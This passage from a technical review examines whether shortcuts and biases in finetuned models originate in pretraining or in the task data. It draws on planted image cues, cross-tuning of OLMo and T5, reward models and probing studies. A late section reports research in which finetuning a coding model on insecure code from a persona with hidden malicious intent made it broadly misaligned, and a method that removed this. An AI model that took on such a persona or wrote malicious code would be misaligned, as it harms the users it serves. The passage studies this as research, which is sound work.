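$$\Delta w = -\eta\,(w \cdot x - y)\,x$$

where $\eta$ is the step size. This change is always a multiple of the input. However long finetuning lasts, the final weights equal the pretrained weights plus some combination of the task inputs, so the model's response to any direction at right angles to all those inputs stays the same. If there are fewer examples than input dimensions, at least one such direction always exists.

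In a toy example, pretraining sets a model's two weights to (1, 1). The task inputs all have the form $(x_1, 0)$, and the target is $3x_1$. Finetuning moves the first weight to 3 and leaves the second at 1. A model that starts from (0, 0) ends at (3, 0) after the same finetuning.

| Input | Score after pretraining and finetuning | Score after training from zero |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 3 | 3 |
| (1, 2) | 5 | 3 |
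| (1, −4) | −1 | 3 |

The two models agree on every input that resembles the task data, so an ordinary test set would not show a difference between them. If a positive score means "yes", they give opposite answers to the last input, entirely because of their different pretraining.

The second weight does change if the second coordinate varies in the task data, but it may change slowly. If that coordinate has variance $s^2$ and is unrelated to the target and to the first coordinate, an average step multiplies the second weight by $1 - \eta s^2$. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $s^2 = 0.01$, about 37 per cent of the original weight remains after 1,000 steps. If the first coordinate has variance 1, the first weight would settle within about 50 steps. Training could therefore look finished long before the model stops relying on the second coordinate.

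Replacing a deep network's classifier for finetuning removes the old link between a cue and a label, but the network can remain sensitive to the cue. The cue then still shifts the internal representation, and the new classifier turns that shift into a bias toward some label, which may be unrelated to the label the cue predicted in pretraining.

Finetuning on SNLI affects how a model treats the word "nobody", since many of the training pairs contain it. In contrast, Steed and colleagues removed the word "gay" from their finetuning data by deleting every Wikipedia comment that contained it, and the pretrained model's biases survived almost intact.

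### Cues planted in image data

Salman and colleagues pasted a small yellow square onto some of the dog photographs in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. They trained a ResNet-18, a fairly small convolutional network, on the altered collection and adapted it to other datasets in which the square never appears. They then added the square to test images that the model had classified correctly and measured the share it now got wrong. Because the square can also cause errors by hiding part of a picture, they compared the result with that of a network pretrained on the unaltered ImageNet.

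When they trained only a new last layer and froze the rest, the square disrupted the network pretrained with squares more than the other network, across a range of target datasets. Finetuning all the layers weakened the effect but didn't remove it. The paper's appendix qualifies this second result. In tests on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, every architecture except ResNet-18 seemed more robust when all the layers could change.

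They then balanced the target data by adding the square equally often to every class. Some of the effect persisted with frozen layers, but it went away with full finetuning. This is roughly what the linear case predicts, since the square now varies in the task data and doesn't help predict the label.

The same thing happened with gender, a less artificial cue than a yellow square. The researchers trained a network to tell old faces from young ones on 4,000 old men, 4,000 young women, 1,000 young men and 1,000 old women. They then finetuned it on photographs of women only, half of them old and half young. The network was still more likely to call a man old, whether or not they froze its layers. Gender corresponds to the second coordinate here because it never varied in the finetuning data.

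The bias also persisted after they added men to the finetuning data and trained only the last layer. The main text describes this dataset as having equal numbers of men and women, but according to the appendix, the plotted result comes from data with 80 per cent women and 20 per cent men. The result is therefore weak evidence that a bias can survive fully balanced data.

The last experiment used cues present in ImageNet and included models trained from scratch. ImageNet has a class for chain-link fences, and networks trained on it tend to predict that class when a picture contains a chain-like pattern. CIFAR-10 has no such class. Salman and colleagues laid the pattern over CIFAR-10's test images. The predictions of networks pretrained on ImageNet and finetuned on CIFAR-10 shifted heavily towards one class, while networks trained only on CIFAR-10 still spread their predictions nearly evenly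 across classes. The same difference appeared with a yellow circle, which ImageNet networks associate with tennis balls. For these cues, the sensitivity came from pretraining, and finetuning on CIFAR-10 did not remove it.

### How much finetuning data it takes

In *Overwriting Pretrained Bias with Finetuning Data*, Wang and Russakovsky (2023) studied cues that do occur in the finetuning data. They first trained a network to classify celebrity photographs by gender, which should make it very sensitive to gender. For comparison, they trained three others to recognise hats, fringes and chubby faces. They then finetuned each network to recognise 11 other attributes, with 1,024 images per attribute, and measured the difference between the false positive rates for women and men.

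The gender network ended up more biased than every comparison network on only four of the 11 attributes (earrings, brown hair, blond hair and bags under the eyes). Pretraining made more difference when the attribute was strongly correlated with gender in the finetuning data, and when gender was easier to see than the attribute. This suggests that pretraining supplied a feature that was easy to use, and the correlation made that feature useful for predicting the attribute.

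The difference between the starting points also shrank with more data. It disappeared at around 512 images for earrings and around 4,096 for eye bags. With all 130,000 images, even a network trained from scratch reached the same accuracy and bias. SNLI is larger still, so pretraining may matter little for its common cue words and more for rare ones, but this assumes that text behaves like photographs of faces, which is far from certain.

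To test whether the finetuning data could correct the bias, Wang and Russakovsky made eye bags a mostly male attribute, with women making up 20 per cent of the people with eye bags in the original finetuning set. They then raised this share, with new images or by reweighting the existing ones, and left the test set unchanged. The network was MoCo, pretrained on unlabelled images. The gaps below are the extra false positives for men.

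| Women's share of eye-bag images | AUC, new images | Gap, new images | AUC, reweighting | Gap, reweighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.892 | 0.45 |
| 30% | 0.88 | 0.27 | 0.886 | 0.34 |
| 40% | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.86 | 0.17 |

A shift of ten points cut the gap by about 40 per cent without reducing accuracy. Reweighting was only 60 to 70 per cent as effective as new images, which fits Serrano and colleagues' suspicion that a few heavily weighted counterexamples are a poor substitute for varied ones.

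Pretraining does not explain the whole gap of 0.46, because the finetuning data also linked eye bags with men. A network without pretraining would have learned some of the same bias. The experiment shows that a modest change to the task data can offset much of the combined bias from pretraining and finetuning.

Wang and Russakovsky also compared two pretrained networks finetuned on identical data to recognise household objects from around the world. About 13 of the 128 finetuning images came from a geographically varied collection. The network pretrained on GeoDE, a dataset collected to be geographically diverse, had the right object among its top five guesses 13.1 per cent of the time, compared with 8.4 per cent for the one pretrained on ImageNet. Replacing about 13 more of the finetuning images with varied ones raised the ImageNet network's score to 21.7 per cent, a larger gain than changing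 the pretraining set produced.

Wang and Russakovsky suggest that Salman and colleagues reached a different conclusion because they froze layers. That can't be the full explanation, since the gender and chain-link effects also appeared with full finetuning. The more important difference is that the cue never varied in the finetuning data of the networks that kept their old sensitivity under full finetuning, whereas Wang and Russakovsky's finetuning images included both men and women.

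### When the task data fit two rules equally well

Sometimes a cue and a better rule fit the task data equally well. Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Which Features Matter*, built 20 tasks of this kind from generated sentences. In one, every positive example has a main verb ending in "-ing" and also contains the word "the", and no negative example has either. A model could get every training example right by learning either the grammatical rule or the rule about "the". Its answers on new sentences where the two rules give different labels show which one it learned.

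Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 RoBERTa models from scratch, three each on 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words of Wikipedia and self-published books. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, whose pretraining text they estimate at 30 billion words. They finetuned all the models on the same data, but in some runs they replaced up to 1 per cent of it with examples that fit only the grammatical rule.

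| Pretraining text | Share of counterexamples at which the grammatical rule began to win |
|---|---|
| 1 million words | The change was still incomplete at 1% |
| 10 million or 100 million words | Between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion words | Between 0.1% and 0.3% |
| About 30 billion words | Already under way with none |

Without counterexamples, only RoBERTa-base used the grammatical rules with any regularity, and even it often used the surface rule. The other models could usually learn to use a grammatical feature when it alone determined the label, although models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words failed on two of the four features. More pretraining text mainly changed which feature a model used when both predicted the label.

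This is good evidence that pretraining can weaken a shortcut like "nobody". RoBERTa-base usually ignored the presence of "the" even when the word predicted the label perfectly. In SNLI, 0.55 per cent of the appearances of "nobody" are counterexamples, and in these tasks that share would have been enough to turn the models pretrained on a billion words away from the shortcut. But RoBERTa still learns shortcuts from natural language inference data. Warstadt and colleagues point out that inference needs a combination of grammar, meaning and knowledge of the world, and they expect a preference for such complex features to need more pretraining than a preference for the simple features they tested.

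The comparison between 1 billion and 30 billion words depends on a single public model, RoBERTa-base. That model was also pretrained on news and web text, and the researchers used smaller models for the smaller corpora, so the amount of text isn't the only thing that changes down the table. Thirty billion words is also small by present standards.

A later paper, *IndoBias* (2026), varied the corpus by pretraining the Indonesian model IndoBERT from scratch separately on web pages, Wikipedia articles and a corpus called Liputan6, and tracked social bias during pretraining. This design isolates the effect of the corpus better than comparing public models does. However, the listed settings include one random seed, and bias during pretraining may not predict what a classifier does after finetuning. Warstadt and colleagues released their 12 models, and finetuning those on SNLI would test more directly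 where that dataset's shortcuts come from.

### Exchanging the finetuning data

Because pretraining large models repeatedly is expensive, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) used two existing models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. Each has a published version that its developers finetuned on instruction data, which consists of requests paired with good responses. OLMo's instruction data was Tulu-2, a collection of conversations, and T5's was Flan, which combines more than 1,000 language tasks. In a procedure they call cross-tuning, Itzhak and colleagues finetuned both models on both datasets, with three random seeds for each combination, and tested the resulting 12 models for 32 cognitive biases.

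The tests compare a neutral question with one that contains irrelevant information. For anchoring, the neutral version asks what share of a budget the model would allocate. The other version first asks whether it intends to allocate more than 74 per cent. The score is the normalised difference between the two answers, from −1 to 1, and a positive score means the model's answer shifted in the direction of the human bias.

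If the biases came from the instruction data, models finetuned on Flan should resemble one another whichever model they started as. To test this, the researchers treated each model's scores as a point in space and measured how well different groupings fit. For a model at average distance $a$ from its own group and $b$ from the other group, the silhouette score is

$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

The score for a grouping is the average over all the models. It is near 1 when the groups are tight and far apart, and near 0 when they overlap completely.

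| Grouping | Silhouette, one score per bias | Silhouette, separate scores per scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |
| Chosen by a clustering algorithm | 0.104 | 0.052 |

Grouping by pretrained model worked best, and it matched or beat the grouping an algorithm found without any information about the models. On two biases where the published OLMo and T5 versions had opposite scores, most cross-tuned models kept the direction of the model they started from.

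Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of these biases. The comparison supports pretraining over instruction data, but the silhouette score of 0.104 is low. In the same analysis, models with different pretraining were only about 12 per cent further apart, on average, than models with the same pretraining. Instruction data also had a detectable effect when the researchers scored the scenarios separately.

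The biases were also hard to find before finetuning. On a test of whether a model accepts valid arguments more readily when their conclusions are believable, OLMo scored 0.04 before instruction tuning and −0.32 after it, while T5 went from −0.03 to 0.50. Itzhak and colleagues explain this by proposing that pretraining creates a latent bias and finetuning brings it out. This is a reasonable reading of the exchange, but it means that both pretraining and finetuning were needed to produce the behaviour.

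The design has two further weaknesses. To save computation, the researchers used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. They checked that this recovered at least 85 per cent of the published models' improvement on a knowledge test, but LoRA may still favour what the models learned in pretraining. OLMo and T5 also differ in architecture, size and pretraining objective, not just pretraining text. The researchers acknowledge that pretraining models from scratch, which they did not do, could strengthen their claims.

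The same pattern appeared in fully finetuned versions of Llama 2 and Mistral, which other developers had trained on Tulu-2 or a collection of ChatGPT conversations. LoRA can't explain that result. Llama 2 and Mistral are also much more alike in design than OLMo and T5, but they still differ in more than their pretraining text.

### Why instruction data can give a different answer

The cross-tuning results suggest that bias comes from pretraining, but Steed and colleagues found that the task data could produce nearly the same occupational bias without any pretraining. The results probably differ because of how directly the finetuning data relates to the behaviour being tested.

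SNLI directly trains a model to answer "contradiction" when the input contains "nobody". To teach anchoring in the same way, an instruction dataset would need many questions that mention an irrelevant number, followed by answers close to that number. Tulu-2 was built to produce helpful conversations and probably has few such examples. If so, most of the 32 biases are similar to the second coordinate in the linear model. Little in the finetuning data would change them, so each model keeps the tendencies it started with.

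Instruction-tuned models also answer in words, so, as with prompted models, pretraining can supply the link between a cue and an answer.

On this account, cross-tuning would give the opposite result for a cue that the finetuning data ties to an answer. One could finetune OLMo and T5 on SNLI, and again on an altered copy in which "nobody" nearly always appears with the label "entailment". Both models would presumably learn whichever association was in their finetuning data. Flan contains many labelled tasks and may well teach task-specific shortcuts, but a test of anchoring or loss aversion would not detect them.

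In *Deep and shallow biases in language models*, Vo, Dang and colleagues (2026) found that finetuning affects some biases differently from others, even within one model. They gave models 4,442 requests such as "Choose a random popular butterfly" and counted a bias when a model gave the same answer in at least 20 of 30 attempts. They called the bias deep if the model also tended to give that answer when they put the question in everyday settings, such as choosing a butterfly for a birthday invitation, and shallow if it did not.

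| Stage of Olmo-3-7B | Deep biases, share of requests | Shallow biases, share of requests |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 9.8% | 8.0% |
| After instruction finetuning | 10.8% | 25.0% |
| After all later training | 12.6% | 38.9% |

The share of deep biases hardly changed, but the biases themselves could have. To check, Vo and colleagues compared the model's favourite answers before and after instruction finetuning. The favourite stayed the same for 62 per cent of the requests with the deepest biases and 21 per cent of those with the shallowest. Much of the stable behaviour was therefore present before finetuning, though the favourite changed for more than a third of even the deepest biases. The study followed one model through its training and did not swap in another pretrained model. The pretrained stage also needed a different prompt format, which could affect the first row.

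### Prompting as the limiting case

Prompting involves no finetuning that could overwrite what a model learned in earlier training. Before *Bias after Prompting*, some of the same researchers ran a smaller study with the same kind of test, in which a model must link a pronoun to one of two occupations. In that study, *Evaluating Gender Bias Transfer between Pre-trained and Prompt-Adapted Language Models*, Mackraz, Sivakumar and colleagues (2024) tried to change the biases of prompted models by asking the models to change them.

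For the smaller Llama 3 model, the average difference between male and female pronouns was 27.8 percentage points with a neutral prompt. A request to promote gender equality lowered it to 25.8, and a request to embrace misogyny raised it to 32.8. Across all the models and prompts tested, the pattern over occupations still correlated at 0.92 or higher with the pattern when the model was only continuing a text. Varying the number of worked examples in the prompt from 3 to 30 also made little difference to that pattern.

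Prompting did reduce bias when the sentence made clear who the pronoun referred to. On those sentences, the smaller Llama's difference fell from 27.7 points to 7.3 when the researchers replaced text continuation with a multiple-choice question. On ambiguous sentences, where the model still relied on its associations, the difference rose from 46.0 points to 48.7.

Mackraz and colleagues call these models pretrained, but they used instruction-tuned versions. They compared two ways of querying the same weights. The comparison shows that a prompt leaves the pattern of bias largely in place, but it doesn't show at which stage of training the model acquired it.

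### Different base models on identical data

A few studies finetune several pretrained models on the same data. *How do datasets, developers, and models affect biases in a low-resourced language?* (2025) did this with Bengali sentiment classifiers. After finetuning on one dataset, the multilingual model mBERT consistently favoured Indian identities, while BanglaBERT, a Bengali model, favoured Bangladeshi ones. With other datasets, the direction of the same model's religious bias depended on the finetuning data. So even with labelled data, either pretraining or the finetuning data could determine the direction of a social bias.

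The most closely controlled comparison concerns reward models, which are language models finetuned to score responses, using pairs in which people preferred one response to the other. Developers then train a chatbot to produce responses that score well. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked ten public reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded the score for every possible one-word answer. Models built on Meta's Llama gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, such as "success", while those built on Google's Gemma favoured words about relationships, such as "love".

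Public models differ in their finetuning, so the researchers trained their own. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama and a 2-billion-parameter Gemma on the same 77,000 preference pairs with identical settings. The difference between the two models was widest at the first checkpoint, narrowed over the next few, and stabilised about a third of the way through training without disappearing.

With another dataset, they varied the number of pairs from 13,000 to 106,000. More data narrowed the difference, and they estimate that it took at least about 100,000 pairs to close most of it. A third base model, Qwen, still differed from both Llama and Gemma after 100,000 pairs. Two public reward models still differed greatly after more than 630,000 pairs, but their developers had used a method designed to preserve some of the base model's abilities, so that example is weaker evidence about ordinary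 finetuning.

These amounts are much larger than the 512 to 4,096 images that erased the effect of pretraining in Wang and Russakovsky's experiment. The tasks are very different, but one plausible reason for the difference is that the images included men and women with and without the attribute, whereas few people rating chatbot responses choose between "love" and "freedom". The number of examples relevant to a bias probably matters more than the size of the dataset.

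Christian and colleagues started from instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Gemma, so the difference could have arisen in either pretraining or instruction tuning. They found the same pattern in the word probabilities of the purely pretrained versions, which places its origin before instruction tuning. But Llama and Gemma also differ in architecture, size and how they divide text into tokens. As with OLMo and T5, the result shows that the starting model matters, but not which of its features is responsible.

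Other comparisons of this kind find smaller or more uneven effects. *RewardBench 2* (2025) reports that reward models slightly favour text written by their own base model, and that this holds when the reward models are grouped by preference data. The preference data also had an effect, since reward models trained on data from the Tulu project favoured Tulu's responses more.

In *Aligning to What?* (2025), preference training left most of the covert dialect bias in Llama 3 and Mistral in place, though Llama 3's changed somewhat more. The only data change that dealt directly with dialect was training on text translated into African American English, which shifted the associations a little further when the researchers left out the standard English versions.

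## Looking for the shortcut before and during finetuning

Most of the comparisons so far need a second model, either pretrained or trained from scratch. Following one pretrained model through finetuning takes less compute. Researchers measure the shortcut before the model has learned from any task data, then again after finetuning on increasing numbers of examples. If the shortcut appears only after the model has learned from labelled examples, the task data was necessary for it, though other factors may also have contributed.

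The shortcut is harder to measure before finetuning, because a pretrained BERT has no classifier for "entailment" and "contradiction" and so gives no answers to score. Researchers can instead train a probe on its internal representation or phrase the task as a prompt that the model completes with a word.

### Probing BERT at each stage

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux (2025), in *Supervised and Unsupervised Probing of Shortcut Learning*, finetuned BERT-large on between 25 and 16,000 MNLI examples, leaving out the neutral ones. They then turned each test pair into two statements, that the hypothesis follows from the premise and that it doesn't, and recorded BERT's representation of each at layer 23 of 24.

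Their supervised probe was a logistic regression trained on the correct labels to tell true statements from false ones. Their unsupervised probe was trained without labels to find a direction in the representation that gives the two statements of a pair opposite values, since only one of them can be true. They measured reliance on the three HANS rules as the difference between a probe's accuracy on MNLI and on HANS (chance accuracy is 0.5).

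| Finetuning data | Supervised, MNLI | Supervised, HANS | Unsupervised, MNLI | Unsupervised, HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.61 | just above 0.5 | just above 0.5 |
| 25 MNLI examples | 0.59 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| 100 | 0.58 | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.69 | 0.53 |
| 8,000 | 0.73 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.51 |
| 16,000 | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.65 | 0.51 |
| 8,000 MNLI and 8,000 HANS | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.65 |

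(The paper's text gives the supervised scores for the mixed data as 0.85 and 0.83, but its five runs average 0.83 on both test sets.)

With the supervised probe, the gap appears between 1,000 and 8,000 examples and closes when the finetuning data include HANS pairs. The HANS score drops to 0.58 and then recovers to 0.72, which Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux call unexpected and difficult to explain. At layer 24, the same two models score 0.64 and 0.67, so part of the drop depends on the choice of layer.

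The gap also appears only in the top layers of the network. In the model finetuned on 16,000 examples, neither supervised score rises above 0.61 in the first 19 layers. At layer 21, the scores are 0.84 on MNLI and 0.57 on HANS.

### What a near-chance score can show

Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux conclude that the HANS rules are absent from pretrained models. The scores of 0.59 and 0.61 are weak support for this. If a probe can extract little about entailment from a representation, it will show little gap between MNLI and HANS, whatever rules the model favours. Vandermeerschen and de Lhoneux recognised this problem and repeated the test on DeBERTa, another pretrained transformer, which scored 0.68 on MNLI and 0.70 on HANS. This makes the result more convincing, but they didn't finetune DeBERTa, so these scores can't be compared with its scores after finetuning.

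A more basic problem is that the supervised probe learned from HANS labels. Every HANS hypothesis consists of words from its premise, so word overlap is equally high for both labels and the probe has to use something else to tell them apart. It may learn to recognise the templates, because each template always has the same label. Whatever the probe uses, its accuracy doesn't show which rule the model would follow. *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias* (2021) notes that the usual definition of probing has drawn extensive criticism.

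The unsupervised probe avoids this problem, and it stays near chance on HANS unless the finetuning data include HANS pairs. But it is unstable across runs. For the model finetuned on 16,000 examples, two of the five MNLI runs scored 0.76 and 0.88, and the other three scored between 0.52 and 0.55.

A more informative test would be to train a probe on the pretrained model's frozen representation with MNLI labels, then test it on HANS. If the probe classified nearly every HANS pair as entailment, the pretrained features would already favour the overlap rule once labels were available.

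### Prompted models before and after finetuning

With a prompt, a pretrained model can make actual predictions before finetuning. In *Avoiding Inference Heuristics in Few-shot Prompt-based Finetuning*, Utama, Moosavi and colleagues (2021) placed a hidden word between the premise and the hypothesis and compared the probabilities that RoBERTa-large gave to "Yes", "Maybe" and "No". They then finetuned the model to predict the right word, using 16 to 512 examples per label and five random samples of each size.

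They tested the MNLI models on HANS, the SNLI models on the Scramble Test and the QQP models on PAWS. The Scramble Test contains pairs such as "The woman is more cheerful than the man" and the same sentence with "woman" and "man" swapped. The last two columns of the table below show F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, and the others show accuracy.

| RoBERTa-large | MNLI | HANS | SNLI | Scramble | QQP | PAWS |
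|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no finetuning | 51.1 | 62.6 | 49.7 | 64.7 | 35.4 | 51.8 |
| Finetuned, 512 per label | 84.3 | 54.8 | 88.1 | 50.1 | 82.1 | 29.6 |
| Finetuned with a penalty | 82.7 | 60.2 | 87.6 | 55.4 | 81.5 | 37.1 |

Finetuning made the model much better at each task but worse at each test built around word overlap. Median accuracy fell below 10 per cent on the HANS pairs that contradict the lexical overlap rule, while accuracy reached 100 per cent on the pairs that agree with it.

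The HANS result is the clearest, because half of HANS is entailment and a model that always gave the same answer would score 50. The score of 62.6 therefore can't come just from a preference for one word. Three other prompts gave scores of 61 to 62 before finetuning and 53 to 56 after. The QQP result is less informative, because a model that gave the same answer for every pair could match the starting F1 of 35.4. RoBERTa could hardly do QQP before finetuning, so a shortcut would have been hard to detect.

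More examples usually mean more training steps, and either could produce the shortcut. In the BERT experiment, training on 25 examples took about 16 updates, and training on 16,000 examples took 10,000 updates. Utama and colleagues separated the two factors by training on a fixed number of examples for different lengths of time. Accuracy on the pairs that contradict the HANS rules fell early and then levelled off. With the same number of steps, a model trained on 32 examples per label did better on HANS than one trained on 512. They conclude that the amount of labelled data matters more than the amount of training, which suggests that the shortcut comes from the task data.

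### Keeping the weights close to their pretrained values

The third row of the table shows their remedy, which penalises finetuning for moving the weights away from where pretraining left them:

$$L = \alpha L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

Here $\theta_i^*$ is the pretrained value of weight $\theta_i$, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The factor $\alpha$ rises during training, so the penalty dominates at first and the task later. On HANS, this method recovered 5.4 of the 7.8 points lost, but it lowered the MNLI score by 1.6 points. It recovered about a third of the lost points on the other two tests. Freezing the lower layers instead gave mixed results.

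With only 32 examples per label, the penalty raised accuracy by 41 points on the pairs that contradict the lexical overlap rule. But it lowered accuracy by 15 points on the pairs that agree with the rule, and by nearly 6 on MNLI. Some of the improvement therefore came from the model answering "entailment" less often.

Utama and colleagues describe the damage as catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses an earlier ability when it trains on new data. The BERT probes suggest a milder interpretation, that the finetuned model may still hold much of the information it needs but no longer use it. After finetuning on 16,000 examples, BERT's own answers on HANS were at chance, but the supervised probe did better on HANS than before finetuning. The two experiments used different models, so this remains a guess about RoBERTa.

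### How easily a model can learn each feature

Pretraining can influence whether a model picks up a shortcut later, during finetuning. *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) proposes that whether a finetuned model uses a shortcut or the proper rule depends on how easily it can extract each feature after pretraining and how many training examples contradict the shortcut.

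They measure extractability by description length. A classifier learns to detect the feature from growing portions of labelled data, and predicts the labels of each new portion before training on it. The total cost in bits is

$$\sum_i \sum_{n=t_i+1}^{t_{i+1}} -\log_2 p_{\theta_i}(y_n \mid x_n)$$

where $\theta_i$ are the weights after training on the first $t_i$ examples. A label that the classifier predicts with 99 per cent confidence costs 0.014 bits, and one it has to guess costs 1 bit. An easy feature soon becomes cheap to predict, so its total is low.

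Lovering and colleagues first tested the idea on LSTMs trained from scratch on sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was always the presence of the number 2, which cost about 0.4 kilobits. The proper rule varied:

| Proper rule | Description length, kilobits |
|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 0.29 |
| It begins with a repeated number | 176 |
| It contains two equal neighbours | 242 |
| Its first and last numbers are equal | 398 |

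There were 200,000 labels, so guessing all of them would have taken 200 kilobits. The last two rules took more because the classifiers overfitted the early portions of the data and made confident mistakes.

The LSTM was tested with the same shortcut but two different proper rules, one harder than the other. When the rule was to look for a 1, the LSTM stopped using the shortcut once 0.1 per cent of the training examples contradicted it. When the rule was the harder one, comparing the first and last numbers, the LSTM kept making errors even when a large share of the examples contradicted the shortcut.

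They then finetuned BERT, RoBERTa, T5 and GPT-2, along with an LSTM that used outside word vectors, to recognise grammatical sentences in 20 generated datasets. In one type of dataset, "No student who was wrong ever resigned" and "The student who was not wrong ever resigned" both contain a negation, but only the first is grammatical. Lovering and colleagues report statistically significant correlations that support their hypothesis.

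This account implies that "nobody" is a particularly persistent cue in natural language inference. Few features are easier to extract than a single word, while entailment is hard to extract, and only 0.5 per cent of the SNLI pairs with "nobody" contradict the shortcut. The figure is about 11 per cent for the overlap rule in MNLI. Pretraining would reduce reliance on either shortcut if it made entailment easier to recognise, and increase it if it mainly made the cue easier to recognise. RoBERTa shows much weaker evidence of bias on QNLI than the LSTM does, which fits the first possibility.

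However, description length reflects the architecture and the optimiser as well as pretraining, because Lovering and colleagues let all the weights change while the classifier learned. Repeating the measurement with random starting weights would show how much of a feature's extractability comes from pretraining.

### Which shortcut comes first

In *Which Shortcut Solution Do Question Answering Models Prefer to Learn?*, Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022) trained BERT-base and RoBERTa-base on questions that every shortcut under study could solve. To see which shortcut the models had learned, they then tested them on questions where only one worked.

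For questions whose answer is part of a passage, looking in the first sentence was a stronger shortcut than looking in the sentence most similar to the question or looking for the right type of name. The models picked it up within the first several hundred steps. For multiple-choice questions, the models eventually relied more on a word associated with correct answers than on word overlap with the passage. In RACE, a collection of English exam questions, that word was "and".

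For multiple-choice questions, the order was reversed early in training, with overlap ahead of the word cue. Shinoda and colleagues suggest that a model needs hundreds of steps to learn which word a particular dataset favours, whereas a transformer may already be able to detect overlap through self-attention. If so, the overlap shortcut builds on an ability the model has before finetuning, while the model must learn the word shortcut from the labels. They didn't train a transformer from random weights, so overlap's early lead could come from pretraining or from the architecture.

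They did find one sign of pretraining's influence. RoBERTa did better than BERT on passage questions that none of the shortcuts could solve, although the two have the same architecture. RoBERTa also had a shorter description length for every shortcut they measured, which means it learned the shortcuts more easily, yet it depended on them less. As in Lovering and colleagues' account, a model's reliance on a shortcut depends on how easy the shortcut is to learn compared with the alternative.

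Their last experiment seems to contradict that account. With 70 per cent counterexamples in the training set, BERT did equally well with and without the first-sentence cue. The "and" cue needed 80 per cent and overlap needed 90, so the easier shortcuts needed fewer counterexamples. But Lovering and colleagues measured error on the counterexamples, whereas this experiment tested for equal accuracy, which also depends on how hard the two groups of questions are. For the other two shortcuts, a gap remained at almost every proportion, even when the great majority of examples were counterexamples. The questions that those shortcuts cannot solve may simply be harder.

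### Correlations that the pretrained model does not expect

*Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* uses the pretrained model's expectations to define what is spurious. Suppose each finetuning example contains a task $T$, such as writing insecure code, and an incidental trait $S$, such as the persona of a programmer hiding malicious intent. The training loss is then roughly

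$$-\log p(T) - \log p(S \mid T)$$

The pretrained model does not consistently link that persona with writing code, so the second term starts high and produces large weight changes. If every example pushes the weights in the same direction, the trait should dominate the overall change. The paper therefore takes the largest component of the weight change from an ordinary finetuning run, then finetunes again while blocking further movement along it. For a 32-billion-parameter coding model, this cut misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 59.1 per cent to zero by one scoring method. The rate of insecure code, which the model was finetuned to write, fell only from 93.9 to 92.3 per cent.

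The paper's theorem assumes that the spurious part is the surprising part, and the experiments don't measure whether it is. As support, the paper cites earlier work in which the same insecure code did not cause broad misalignment when it was presented as teaching material. But a model that had fully absorbed a teacher's persona would not give misaligned answers either, so this result doesn't show that the trait was less surprising or that the model learned less of it.

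The account also fits chatbots better than SNLI classifiers, because a new SNLI classifier has no systematic expectation about which label goes with "nobody". The proposal could still be useful for models that answer in words. Researchers could record how improbable each correlation in a finetuning set is under the pretrained model, and check whether the most improbable ones become the strongest shortcuts.

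### Early and late layers in image networks

Tsoy and Konstantinov (2025), in *On Measuring Localization of Shortcuts in Deep Networks*, asked which layers of an image classifier produce a shortcut. They trained pairs of networks in parallel, one on clean images and one on images with a planted cue, and made them share some layers. In one dataset, the cue was a faint or strong digit in the corner of each image. The digit matched the image's class in at least 15 of 16 training images, and in at least 127 of 128 for the results below. Networks trained on these images made more errors on clean tests, and Tsoy and Konstantinov used the shared layers to find where the extra errors came from.

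No single block of layers caused the extra error. In a small vision transformer with the strong digit, training the first three of six blocks only on clean images removed about 81 per cent of it. Training those blocks and the next two on the altered images, and only the final layer on clean ones, removed about 80 per cent. The early layers had picked up the digit but kept most of the information about the objects. This resembles the BERT result, in which a probe could find information that the model's answers did not reflect.

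The study also compares networks pretrained on ImageNet with networks of the same design trained from scratch. These are error rates on clean test images:

| Network and cue | Pretrained, clean → altered training data | From scratch, clean → altered training data |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, faint digit | 6.9% → 29.2% | 6.7% → 46.1% |
| ResNet-18, faint digit | 4.1% → 11.3% | 6.7% → 35.1% |
| ResNet-18, background behind a bird | 2.1% → 18.2% | 7.1% → 36.7% |
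| VGG-11, gender as a cue to hair colour | 6.0% → 21.3% | 6.3% → 20.5% |

Tsoy and Konstantinov say that training from scratch made shortcut learning worse. This is true for the digits and backgrounds, but the gender cue lowered accuracy about as much with or without pretraining. The first row is the most useful because the two networks were equally accurate after training on clean data, so the from-scratch network's larger drop in accuracy can't be due to a general weakness at the task. Pretraining made this network less dependent on a cue from the task data, though the result may not carry over to text.

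### Tendencies that stay hidden until finetuning

A model can score zero for a shortcut before finetuning and still be predisposed to learn it. This was true of some of the cognitive biases in the cross-tuning experiments. A researcher who measured only one model before and after finetuning would have attributed those biases to the instruction data alone.

The same doubt applies to the HANS results. Utama and colleagues also finetuned RoBERTa-base and two sizes of BERT on 512 MNLI examples per label. All three ended within 0.1 points of 50 on HANS, while RoBERTa-large ended at 54.8. The labelled data brought out the shortcut in every model, but not to the same degree, and the models differ in both pretraining and size.

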